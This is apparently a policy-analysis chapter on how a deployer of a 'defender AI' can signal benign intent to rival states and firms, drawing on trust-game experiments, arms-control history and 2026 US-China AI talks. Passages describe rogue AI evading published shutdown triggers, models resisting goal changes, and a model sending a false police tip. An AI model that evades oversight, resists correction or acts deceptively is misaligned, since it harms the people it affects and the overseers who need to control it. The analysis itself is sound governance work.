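In the Purdue experiment on Kydd's trust game, Yoder and Haynes asked each player after the first round to guess whether the partner was benign and to state a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. A correct guess earned 50 cents. As Kydd's model predicts, cooperation raised trust more when the first stake was larger.

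When cooperating first was worth the risk, benign players still refused 43 per cent of the time, and those who refused were slower to trust. After seeing the partner cooperate, they raised their estimate that it was benign by about 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. They also earned less money. In one version of the game, refusing earned an average of 65 cents and cooperating first earned 91. Players repeated the game between 24 and 43 times per session, and practice did not noticeably change their behaviour.

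That gap of six points could decide whether a signal works. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of attack at 42 per cent and will act if its estimate is above 20. A drop of 25 points brings the estimate to 17, so the rival holds back, but a drop of 19 leaves it at 23, so the rival acts. The students' averages are only an illustration, because nobody knows how far a government's estimate would move. Yoder and Haynes argue that the burden of proof now falls on those who expect reassurance to work well.

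People also find bad news about a foreign state easier to believe than good news. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, described in *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), respondents took aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility and doubted conciliatory ones. Mobilising a small part of an army looked aggressive to them, while withdrawing even a large part did not look conciliatory. If officials in the rival's government react similarly, one unexplained trace of the defender AI in its networks could outweigh a year of punctual incident records.

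In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to test how a person's existing outlook affects their reading of a peaceful signal. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their opinion, so costly signals pushed hawks and doves further apart. Americans were already arguing about that agreement along party lines, so the effect may be weaker for an unfamiliar subject such as defender AI, at least until politicians take sides on it.

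A deployer could easily mistake this sort of polarisation for success. Suppose the rival's foreign minister puts the chance of an attack at 15 per cent and its defence minister puts it at 40. A signal lowers the foreign minister's estimate to 5 and leaves the defence minister's unchanged. The foreign minister's staff will sound warmer, but he already opposed sabotage. The defence minister still favours it and probably controls the people who would carry it out.

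Politicians seem to differ in the same way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how the politicians judged another country's resolve. The size of these effects varied with each politician's views on foreign policy rather than with military or political experience. This is better news for senders than Quek's result, perhaps because rating a country's resolve in a survey is easier than staking money on it. However, the experiment tested threats rather than reassurances.

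Nobody appears to have tested how people read a signal about a defender AI. The experiments above used armies, territory, a nuclear agreement or sums of money, and nearly all the subjects were students or members of the American public. The finding that suspicious people are harder to reassure probably carries over, because it depends more on the receiver than on the weapon, but the size of any effect probably doesn't. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving retired officials from several countries the same description of a defender AI, varying whether its owner had made a promise, admitted inspectors or confined the system, and asking them how likely an attack is.

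### What leaders and intelligence services watch

According to *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, costly signalling theory cannot explain why they believe some signals and dismiss others. In the best-known archival work on the question, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union.

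She found that leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and to evidence that fitted what they already believed, while intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Neither group relied on costly actions as consistently as signalling theory would predict.

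Jimmy Carter's advisers, for example, drew different conclusions from the same Soviet interventions in Africa. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the Soviets were following a plan for expansion, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought they were taking opportunities as they arose. Ronald Reagan's administration at first dismissed Mikhail Gorbachev's moves as propaganda, but Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over repeated meetings. The intelligence agencies still judged Soviet intentions largely by the Soviet arsenal.

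Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, believing that Hitler would keep his word. A rival's advisers will know of such cases and may discount what their leader learns in personal meetings.

The agency therefore has to provide one kind of evidence for the rival's leader and another for the rival's intelligence service. The leader may remember a frank conversation with the head of the agency long after forgetting the terms of an inspection agreement. The service will look for something to count. A defender AI offers very little, so the service will probably count chips, engineers, budgets and intrusions. If the agency doubles its computing power to run faster hunts at home, the service will record a system with twice the capacity to attack, so the agency should explain the purchase before the service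 finds it.

A rival may also be watching for warning signs that no outsider would guess. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began an operation called RYAN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB told its officers abroad to report signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and drives to collect blood. Some officers thought this absurd but sent in reports anyway, because Moscow wanted them. Britain learned about this only because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London, was secretly working for British intelligence.

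A defender AI's deployer could show the warning signs on a similar list without knowing it. During an outbreak of rogue AI, the agency would call in its night staff, cancel leave and take computing power from other projects, just as it would before an attack. The agency should tell the rival in advance what its emergency routine looks like, and have the duty officer on the hotline say when the routine has begun.

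### Reactions to American AI

The rival may also see a signal where nobody meant to send one. Chinese military researchers did so with AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. AlphaGo was made by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, but according to Xiao (2025), whom Patell and Guest quote, the researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

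Governments can buy or take over what companies build, but military researchers also have a reason to stress foreign threats, because threats bring in research money. Their articles may reflect the case for a bigger budget more than what commanders believed. The researchers may also have assumed that American companies work as closely with the armed forces as Beijing wants Chinese companies to.

The rival will therefore judge the security agency partly by products the agency has nothing to do with. If a company in the agency's country releases a powerful hacking model the week after the agency lets inspectors in, the rival may treat both events as parts of one policy.

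A signal can alarm a rival even when the rival believes it. When Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected defenders, it explained that the model was too dangerous to release widely. A Chinese official who believed this would conclude that American companies now held a dangerous tool that China did not, so a more convincing case for restraint made the model look more worrying to anyone outside the programme. The same will be true of a deployer that justifies its tight control of a defender AI by telling the world how powerful the system is.

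The Chinese reactions to Mythos described earlier come from a few journalists, consultants and unnamed officials. They reveal little about how China's military or its leaders read the decision, and writers in China have to consider what the censors will allow. A deployer that relied on the press would learn the range of possible readings, but not which one the people planning for sabotage held.

### Signs that a signal has failed

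The rival's behaviour is better evidence than its newspapers. Four reactions should make the agency suspect that its signal has failed, though each also has an innocent explanation.

| Reaction | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The message reached the wrong office, or ministries are still arguing about the answer | Ask who is handling it, then repeat the step |
| A crash programme to match the defender AI | The rival fears rogue AI too, or approved the money before the signal | Compare the dates of budgets, hiring and chip orders with the date of the signal, and ask whether the programme will accept the same limits |
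| Demands for the same capability | The rival wants its own networks protected | Offer fixes and warnings without the system itself, and see whether the demands continue |
| Hardening against the defender AI | The rival is closing holes that any intruder could use | See whether it announces general repairs, or only measures aimed at the traces the agency's system leaves |

The agency should not check any of this by entering the rival's networks. If the rival caught the agency there, the signal would fail.

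A reaction should worry the agency less if a reassured rival would often react the same way. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival believed its signal. It guesses that a reassured rival would reply within three months 40 per cent of the time, and an unconvinced one 10 per cent of the time. Three months of silence would then lower the chance that the rival believed the signal from 50 to 40 per cent. If a reassured rival would start a crash programme 10 per cent of the time and an unconvinced one 50 per cent of the time, news of such a programme would lower the chance from 50 to about 17 per cent. The agency should treat silence as weak evidence and spend its effort finding out when the programme began.

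Hardening is the most difficult of these reactions to interpret, because it can be a good sign. A rival that disconnects its most important systems has less to lose by waiting, so its threshold for sabotage rises. It may have done this because it has decided to live with the defender AI, or because it is preparing to strike first and wants to protect itself from retaliation. A rival that plans to wait has no reason to hide most of its repairs and may even ask for help with them, while one preparing a strike would prefer to work quietly.

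A signal can fail because the rival missed it, didn't believe it, or believed it but wanted more reassurance. If the rival missed the signal, the agency can send it again through a better channel. If the rival thinks the inspectors aren't independent, sending more of them would waste money, and the agency should let the rival choose some. If the rival accepts that the system cannot leave its gateway but fears a second, hidden system, the agency has to offer a signal that covers the rest of its computing power.

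A competing firm might react by blocking the deployer's system from its servers, complaining to a regulator or hiring away the engineers who built it. But companies also do these things for ordinary commercial reasons. If the firm complains to a regulator, a request for an independent audit of the defender AI suggests fear, while a request for a share of the deployer's customers probably doesn't.

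### Asking what would count as proof

The agency can avoid much of this investigation by asking the rival beforehand what it would accept as evidence. Suppose the agency plans to open its laboratory to foreign visitors, which would cost 8. The rival might care far more about a copy of the gateway's logs, which would cost the agency 2. Or it might say that nothing the agency has proposed would change its mind, in which case the agency can avoid the expense.

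The rival has reasons to answer dishonestly. It may ask for more than it needs, request access that would help it break in, or hide its relief so that concessions keep coming. A rival that already plans sabotage may claim to be satisfied. Asking "what will you do if we do this?" is better than asking "what do you want?", because the agency can later compare the rival's conduct with its answer. If the rival names a proof, receives it and at once demands another without giving a reason, that is also evidence about its intentions.

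Both sides should also write the answers down. In late 1962, after conversations with Americans, Soviet officials believed that Washington would accept about three inspections a year on Soviet soil to police a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev offered two or three. Kennedy replied that his side had meant eight to ten, and the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, denied ever naming the lower number. The following spring Khrushchev complained to an American visitor that Washington had made him look foolish. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection.

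In back-channel talks, which are private contacts outside the normal diplomatic routine, an official who has to denounce the defender AI in public may explain which feature frightens the generals. He has little to lose by lying, though, and he may not know what the generals think. The agency should ask the same questions through at least two channels that don't report to each other, such as diplomats and scientists, and look into any difference between the answers. Chinese and Western AI scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, so one such channel already exists. The agency most needs to hear from people in the rival's defence ministry and intelligence services, where suspicion is likely to be strongest and where any sabotage would begin.

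Competition law limits what the firm can discuss privately with its competitor, so the firm could send its questions through an auditor that both companies trust and ask only about security.

The agency can also test a signal before sending it. Its own officials are poor judges because they know the agency is benign and can't easily imagine not knowing it. The agency could instead write one file describing everything the rival would be able to see and another describing what a hostile agency would do to look benign, then ask outsiders, including some who are suspicious of it, which file describes the honest agency.

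If twelve readers take the test and seven choose correctly, they have probably learned nothing from the signal, because they would do at least that well by guessing nearly two times in five. Ten correct answers would be much more encouraging, since guessing would do that well only about one time in fifty. The agency should ask the readers who chose wrongly to explain why, and change the signal to meet their objections before it spends anything on the real one.

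## Staying credible when power, leaders or events change

Outside readers can judge the agency only as it is today, so the rival has to guess how it will behave once its defender AI is ready. By then the agency may have more power, a new head and a newer AI model. A real outbreak may also force it to act on the rival's networks within hours.

### A stronger deployer

A penalty deters an attack only if it outweighs the gain when the deployer could attack, which may be years after it accepted the penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose the agency's country accepts a forfeit of 100 and AI then grows its economy by 30 per cent a year. After five years the economy is 3.7 times as large, and losing 100 hurts about as much as losing 27 would have at the start. If its leaders still value an attack at 100, the forfeit no longer deters them.

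A good record also loses value, because the agency earned it while others could still retaliate. Learning more about the agency would not solve the problem either. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that a coming shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

The simplest way to make a forfeit grow with its owner's economy, as Patell and Guest propose, is to set it as a share. The agency's country could agree to keep a tenth of all its AI chips in the host country, so the forfeit would grow whenever it built more. The rival would then need a reliable count of every chip the country owned. The deployer would also have to keep sending chips abroad when it was strongest and least needed the rival's goodwill, so it should send each year's share before switching on the new chips at home.

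They also suggest returning the deposit a fixed time after the deployer reaches some milestone in AI development. The rival could use the interval to catch up or to negotiate a lasting settlement. For a defender AI, the milestone might be passing a set test of its ability to break into protected machines. The rival should worry more about the deployer claiming to have reached the milestone early than late, because a hostile agency would want to start the waiting period before its system was ready, get its deposit back, and then attack. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm the test result, which means showing them how good the system is at breaking in.

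A fixed payment becomes smaller relative to a firm's revenue as the firm grows. The contract could instead set the payment as a share of worldwide revenue, much as European competition law caps fines at 10 per cent of a company's turnover.

### A deployer that changes its mind

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump assured China's leader, Xi Jinping, that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). A Chinese official would notice that this assurance covers only the time both men are in power. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a defender AI could easily outlast it.

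A new leader may have different aims from the previous one, and the same leader's aims may change once an attack looks easy. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival has little past behaviour to judge by and may assume the worst.

A rival that is convinced the agency is benign today may still act if the agency is too likely to turn hostile before its defender AI is ready. Let p be the chance of that change. The rival waits only if p is no greater than C/L, the same threshold as before. In the running example that threshold is 20 per cent, so the rival waits if p is 15 per cent but acts if p is 25 per cent, even though it is certain that the agency means no harm at the time.

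The more a rival suspects that the agency is already hostile, the less risk it can accept that the agency will turn hostile later. If it sees a 12 per cent chance that the agency is hostile now, it can accept only about a 9 per cent chance that a benign agency will turn hostile.

Patell and Guest present this result as a way for a binding penalty to fail, but in their game a penalty as large as G deters a deployer that turns hostile later just as well as one that was hostile all along. It fails only if the deployer comes to value an attack at more than the penalty. They probably have this case in mind, since they define type by how much leaders think they would gain. If the agency has accepted a forfeit of 100 and a new president values an attack at 150, he attacks and still gains 50. A penalty set well above G therefore protects the rival against most changes of leader, while a signal that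 only reveals what the present leader wants does not.

The risk also accumulates. If the agency has a 5 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that it does so within five years is about 23 per cent. A rival that had to decide today about all five years would act against it, but a rival that can decide again next year, and could still stop the agency then, faces only this year's 5 per cent. Renewing a signal helps because it gives the rival fresh evidence while the rival can still respond. Once the defender AI is too strong to sabotage, the rival has to accept all the later risk at once, so the months just before that may be the most dangerous. The agency could reduce this danger by leaving the rival a permanent way to stop the system, such as a shared off switch at the gateway, but a rogue AI might also find that weakness.

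Patell and Guest recommend continuous diplomacy. Regular meetings refresh the assurance and help the deployer see whether the rival is considering preventive action. A hostile leader could also offer reassuring words, so each renewal should repeat an action that such a leader would dislike. For example, every new head of the agency could readmit the inspectors within a month of taking office. But the rival can use each fixed date to ask for more, and a renewal delayed by a budget dispute looks like a change of intentions.

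The deployer could also appoint officials with a record of restraint to the posts that control the system. Patell and Guest think this is weak by itself, because foreigners may not know about that record and the officials may behave differently once they have far more power.

Notice periods give more protection. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Richard Nixon signed, lasted into George W. Bush's presidency. In December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia disliked the decision but had half a year to prepare. An agreement on a defender AI could require a year's notice of withdrawal and confine the system to its owner's networks during that year. This would hurt an honest deployer that discovered its rival was cheating, because it would have to wait a year to respond.

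A firm that was no threat to its competitor can suddenly become one if somebody buys it. Its contract with the competitor should bind any buyer, and could suspend the defender AI's access to outside networks until the new owners sign. These terms might lower the sale price a little, and the suspension would leave customers without help if an outbreak began during the takeover.

### A new model without the old limits

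A year after the inspectors test the defender AI, the agency may be using a different one. A successor trained from scratch has whatever limits its developers give it. Patell and Guest point out that a model that still has all its limits could also help build a successor that has none. The original model might also invent things that its limits don't cover. A defender AI that is barred from entering foreign networks could still discover a new way into them, which the agency's human hackers could use.

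Patell and Guest consider making each model refuse to help build a successor unless the successor has the same guarantee. Engineers cannot yet make even one model follow its rules reliably, and this scheme would have to work across many generations. It would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to change a model's goals when they find a mistake, and the scheme would preserve bad rules along with good ones. For a defender AI the idea is close to self-defeating, because a system that resists its owner's attempts to change it already has one of the main traits of a rogue AI.

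The commitment is better written about the deployer than about a named model. The agency could promise that no system it runs will enter the rival's networks without consent, and define "system" by ability, so that the promise covers anything able to break into an agreed set of test machines. Limits outside the model also carry over more easily when the model is replaced, because the new one still has to pass through the gateway run by the neutral operator and still needs the same digital keys. However, a more capable model may find a way around a gateway that held its predecessor, so the inspectors would have to test the new model and the gateway together after each upgrade.

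If a new version arrives every 12 weeks and those tests take four weeks, the agency runs an outdated defender a third of the time, possibly against a newer rogue AI. It could reduce the problem by using the new version immediately at home, where the rival has less to fear, and using the approved version abroad until the tests are over.

Patell and Guest suggest a much more speculative safeguard, an automatic lock that also punishes attempts to build a system without limits. The lock would deter a hostile successor programme only if somebody could detect the programme, which would require monitoring how the deployer uses its large data centres. Without such monitoring, the rival has to rely on the expense and difficulty of building a second system in secret.

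### Acting within hours

Suppose a rogue AI has copied itself into the computers of a rival's hospitals and power companies, and the number of copies is doubling every two hours. The agency's defender AI could probably remove them. For relations with the rival, the safest course is still to send it the means to recognise the copies and let its own staff remove them. But the staff may be too few or too slow, and the copies may already be attacking the agency's country. If the agency sends its defender into the rival's networks to remove them, that will look like an attack.

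In an invented example, the rival starts with a 15 per cent estimate that the agency is hostile. It expects that in a given year a benign agency has a 5 per cent chance of entering its networks uninvited, and a hostile one a 50 per cent chance. When it finds the agency's system in its networks, its estimate rises to 64 per cent, far above its threshold of 20 per cent.

Suppose the rival expects a warning before 90 per cent of benign entries but only 20 per cent of hostile ones, since a warning gives it time to disconnect machines. Its estimate that the entry is hostile rises to about 93 per cent if no warning came and falls to 28 per cent if one did. Suppose a warning came, and the rival's own staff then find copies of the rogue AI on the machines the agency named. The rival would expect this in 95 per cent of benign entries but only 30 per cent of hostile ones, because a hostile agency would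 have to plant the copies. Its estimate falls to 11 per cent, which is low enough for it to hold back, though neither the warning nor the copies would have been enough alone.

| Measure | What it is evidence of | How a hostile deployer could use it as cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | The deployer gave up surprise | It warns of a small hunt and attacks elsewhere, or warns too late for anyone to disconnect |
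| Published triggers | The entry fits a rule that the deployer wrote before the outbreak | It releases a rogue AI itself to set off the trigger |
| Consent | The operator wanted help | It pressures an operator, or uses access to one machine to reach others |
| Hotline | An official has taken responsibility for the entry | It keeps the rival talking while the attack continues |
| Evidence afterwards | What the system did, where the rival's own logs agree | It edits the record to hide a backdoor |

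Giving rivals prior notice slows down a benign deployer. If the copies its defender must hunt double every two hours, there will be eight times as many after a six-hour warning, but only about 40 per cent more after a one-hour warning. An hour is enough for a rival to unplug its most sensitive systems only if the message reaches the right people. When scientists launched a research rocket from Norway in January 1995, Norway had notified Russia, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The agency should therefore send its warning to the rival's network defenders as well as its foreign ministry, and ask for a reply.

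**Published triggers.** *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, a December 2026 opinion article by Wasinger and Yang, proposes emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI within the United States. Because a threat may unfold in hours, the law would define the triggers beforehand and require independent verification of the threat. Courts and Congress would review each use afterwards, and the powers would expire automatically. A deployer could apply the same rules to entries abroad. Independent verification matters most because it makes a staged emergency harder to pass off as real, and at least one verifier should be someone the rival trusts. The drawback is that a rogue AI could read the published triggers and stay just below them.

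Wasinger and Yang also want the United States to be able to cut dangerous foreign AI off from American networks. This is much better for relations with a rival than hunting abroad, because the deployer acts only on its own side of the border. But it doesn't remove the rogue AI, and a rival that suddenly lost its connections might suspect that an attack was coming.

A company in the rival's country may ask the defender AI for help that its government would have refused. Consent is therefore convincing only if the government has agreed in advance which operators may give it. Even then, the permission should name the machines and expire within days, and the operator should be able to end it at any time. Waiting for permission can cause a serious delay if the operator's staff are asleep or the rogue AI has taken over their email.

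A hotline helps in a crisis only if the other side answers. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. An agency that enters a rival's systems uninvited should expect the same response, so it should call before it goes in. A hostile agency would readily make the same call, so the rival should ask for facts it can check, such as which machines are involved, and keep disconnecting systems while it talks.

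**Evidence afterwards.** AI firms have been slow to notice and disclose what their systems have done. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that its agents had breached a government site, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by the co-founder of a company that sells security services. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The article advises victims to treat an agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim and to rely on logs that the agent could not alter. Despite the author's commercial interest, this is sound advice for a rival too. The agency could promise a full record within 48 hours, and the rival could compare it with its own logs. This check would miss a backdoor that appears in neither record, so the rival should rebuild its most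 important machines anyway.

None of these measures makes an uninvited entry safe, so the agency should enter uninvited only when waiting would clearly cause more harm than a clash with the rival.

Breaking into a competitor's servers would be a crime even in an emergency, but the firm can more easily stop a rogue AI on computers it owns and rents to the competitor. The competitor can consent to this in advance in the rental contract. A hostile firm could abuse that clause by calling the competitor's ordinary work a rogue AI, so the contract should allow the firm only to freeze the software and keep a copy, which an outside auditor would examine the same day.

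### The channel between the United States and China

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed on a separate dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese ministry continued to use "AI".

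Disagreeing over the name does little harm, but disagreeing over what counts as an "incident" could. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. A US definition already exists, though it was written for another purpose. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two US security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice for companies that train or test powerful agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the limits its operator set.

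If the channel used that definition, a rogue AI would count as an incident, but the defender AI chasing it would not, because its owner had ordered the hunt. China would probably care more about the defender. The channel should therefore cover any unexplained AI activity on the other side's networks, whoever ordered it. The agencies' advice does tell companies to keep evidence, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government, which would give American officials information to pass on.

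The reported results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November were broader and vaguer. China Money Network reports that, according to the Chinese readout, the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and cooperate more on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control, which is looser wording. The White House had not yet issued a readout, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

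Bessent's version of the understanding could directly limit a defender AI. A system that entered Chinese networks on its own initiative might break the understanding if the entry counted as a major military action, a term nobody has defined. If an official had to approve each entry, the hunt would start later, but China would know whom to hold responsible.

None of these reports mentions a definition of an incident, a list of officials or an opening date for the channel. Analysts had not expected much more. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a few days earlier, called a hotline "a step in the right direction". He added that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence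 in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the reason, the United States may become less willing to talk as China catches up.

Washington also tightened its controls on Chinese firms' access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, which could also build trust. The newspaper expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On 3 December, Wasinger and Yang still listed a crisis channel with Beijing among the things Washington should establish.

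### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has no reported power to run a defender AI, though its name suggests one more than that of any other American body. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump's post gave no indication of the force's authority.

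*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the committee on reporting and response and is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government about hacks and other problems. "Response" here seems to mean better coordination, since STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force will consider how the government could respond to incidents better under existing authorities.

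The force's later work has been similar. In November its members discussed how to persuade banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, but announced no duty to report them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. By early December AI companies had agreed with the government that the independent committee overseeing their White House accord should meet by 31 January 2027, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. Wasinger and Yang want the force to go much further, but concede that in 120 days it could only design their emergency system and propose legislation, not build the system.

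This may not reassure China. The force's chairman oversees the American intelligence agencies, one of its vice chairs works at the Pentagon, and both the agencies and the Pentagon can already operate on foreign networks without a new mandate. If the force recommends a power to shut down rogue AI, foreign governments will want to know whether that power is limited to the United States and who would have to approve an exception.

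## Choosing a set of signals: a worked case

Limiting a shutdown power to American networks would reassure foreign governments, but a rogue AI could then hide on foreign networks. Many of the signals described so far similarly weaken the defence. A deployer therefore needs a set of signals that keeps the rival from taking preventive action while leaving the defender AI able to do its job.

### What reassurance costs the defence

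Vermeer chose to study AI tools partly because the United States could, in theory, use them alone, at short notice and all over the world. Reassuring rivals reduces each of these advantages. The agency cannot act alone if operators must consent, it cannot act at once if it must give warning, and a limit on its reach excludes some networks.

Disclosing limits is also dangerous. If the agency tells the rival's government exactly which networks its system will never enter, a rogue AI that has broken into that government's email can read the list and move to those networks. The rival could also run its own hacking operations from them.

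*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, argues that arms control is rare mainly because of this kind of problem. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers itself. Better monitoring tools don't always help, because the information used to check an agreement can also give a military advantage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out in looking at technologies such as small satellites and AI. If the rival's analysts ran a capable AI over the agency's gateway logs, they would be more confident that the system had not left the agency's network, but they would also learn more about how the agency defends itself.

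A commentary in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to checks on AI, but warns that the comparison with nuclear treaties has limits. Some of those treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equals and could hurt each other. A race that might end in a lasting monopoly on powerful AI may offer no such basis for restraint. A defender AI is probably closer to the nuclear case, since its owner would still be vulnerable to retaliation.

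Visible restraint may also weaken the agency's warning to foreign companies with careless safeguards. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes a related problem he calls the assurance dilemma. When a state makes its threats more believable, its promise not to punish those who comply becomes less believable, and reassuring signals can make the state look irresolute. He studied threats over nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and deliberately left out states that only want to show they mean no harm. The agency has to convince the rival both that it won't attack and that it will act if the rival lets a rogue AI loose and does nothing.

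These two messages conflict less than they seem to, because a threat works only if the target can avoid punishment by complying. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, though it never told the whole truth about its past work. Its leaders came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever they did. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. A rival that expects the agency to break in regardless has just as little reason to clean up its own networks or to admit that it has lost control of a system. A clear limit on uninvited entry gives the rival a reason to do both.

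In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025), Pauly argues that deterrence and reassurance complement each other between the two Koreas. He wants to revive parts of a 2018 military agreement that created no-fly zones and removed guard posts from the demilitarised zone. He also warns against showing off the ability to target the other side's leaders, because this gives them a reason to strike first. By the same reasoning, the agency should give up tools aimed at the rival's command networks and keep strong defences at home.

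*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) presents a model in which threats are useful in most disputes because they can win a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. Shifting power can create that danger, and power would be shifting while the agency built a defender AI. The agency should therefore accept burdensome limits to reassure a rival that might sabotage it, but not governments that never would.

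*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* also covers false assurances, including Hitler's during the Sudetenland crisis. In September 1938 he called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, and six months later his troops occupied Prague. A rival that remembers this will want more than verbal assurances from the agency.

Officials may object to weakening the defence for a rival's benefit. Patell and Guest reply that the state showing restraint benefits too, because it avoids a war that would be extremely costly even if it won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. But they also warn that adversaries may press a state that is good at making commitments to accept unreasonable ones.

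### Keeping the cost down

The agency can share the details of the defender AI's limits with inspectors alone, who would tell the rival whether the system can get past its gateway but not how the gateway catches an attempt. An inspector chosen by the rival might pass secrets home. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping the defender AI in a separate building, away from other secret work. The inspectors should keep their notes on computers with no outside connection, because the notes would be as useful to a rogue AI as to a spy.

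Limiting a defender AI's reach often weakens it less than limiting its speed. Suppose the rogue AI that doubles every two hours has 1,000 copies, 100 of them in the rival's networks. If the agency has to wait six hours before acting anywhere, it will face 8,000. If it is instead barred only from the rival's networks and immediately removes the other 900, the remaining 100 will take nearly seven hours to grow back to 1,000. The rival's staff have that long to remove them. If they fail, the agency may be no better off than if it had waited.

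Limiting the system's reach also preserves its ordinary uses. As Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*, nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states that want to restrict the military uses don't want to lose the civilian ones. A defender AI that stays on its owner's networks can still protect that country's hospitals and banks.

The agency and the rival can also agree in advance on emergency exceptions. Patell and Guest warn that when states negotiate the conditions under which a weapon unlocks, each will favour conditions it secretly knows how to fake. An exception should therefore depend on something the agency doesn't control, such as a request from the rival's own network defenders or independent verification of the threat.

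### Three signals from the security agency

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a rival could combine several pieces of evidence. Nobody has measured them for a real government.

The rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the agency is hostile, and it will hold back if it puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent or less. The agency then pays for other countries' defences against rogue AI, restricts its system's reach, and accepts inspectors. The rival knows that some hostile deployers would do the same.

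The easiest way to apply Bayes' rule is to imagine 1,000 deployers, of which 400 are hostile, and count how many of each type would have sent all the signals observed so far.

| Signal | Benign deployers that would send it | Hostile deployers that would send it | Benign deployers left | Hostile deployers left | Chance that the agency is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 600 | 400 | 40 per cent |
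| Funding others' defences | 100 per cent | 80 per cent | 600 | 320 | 35 per cent |
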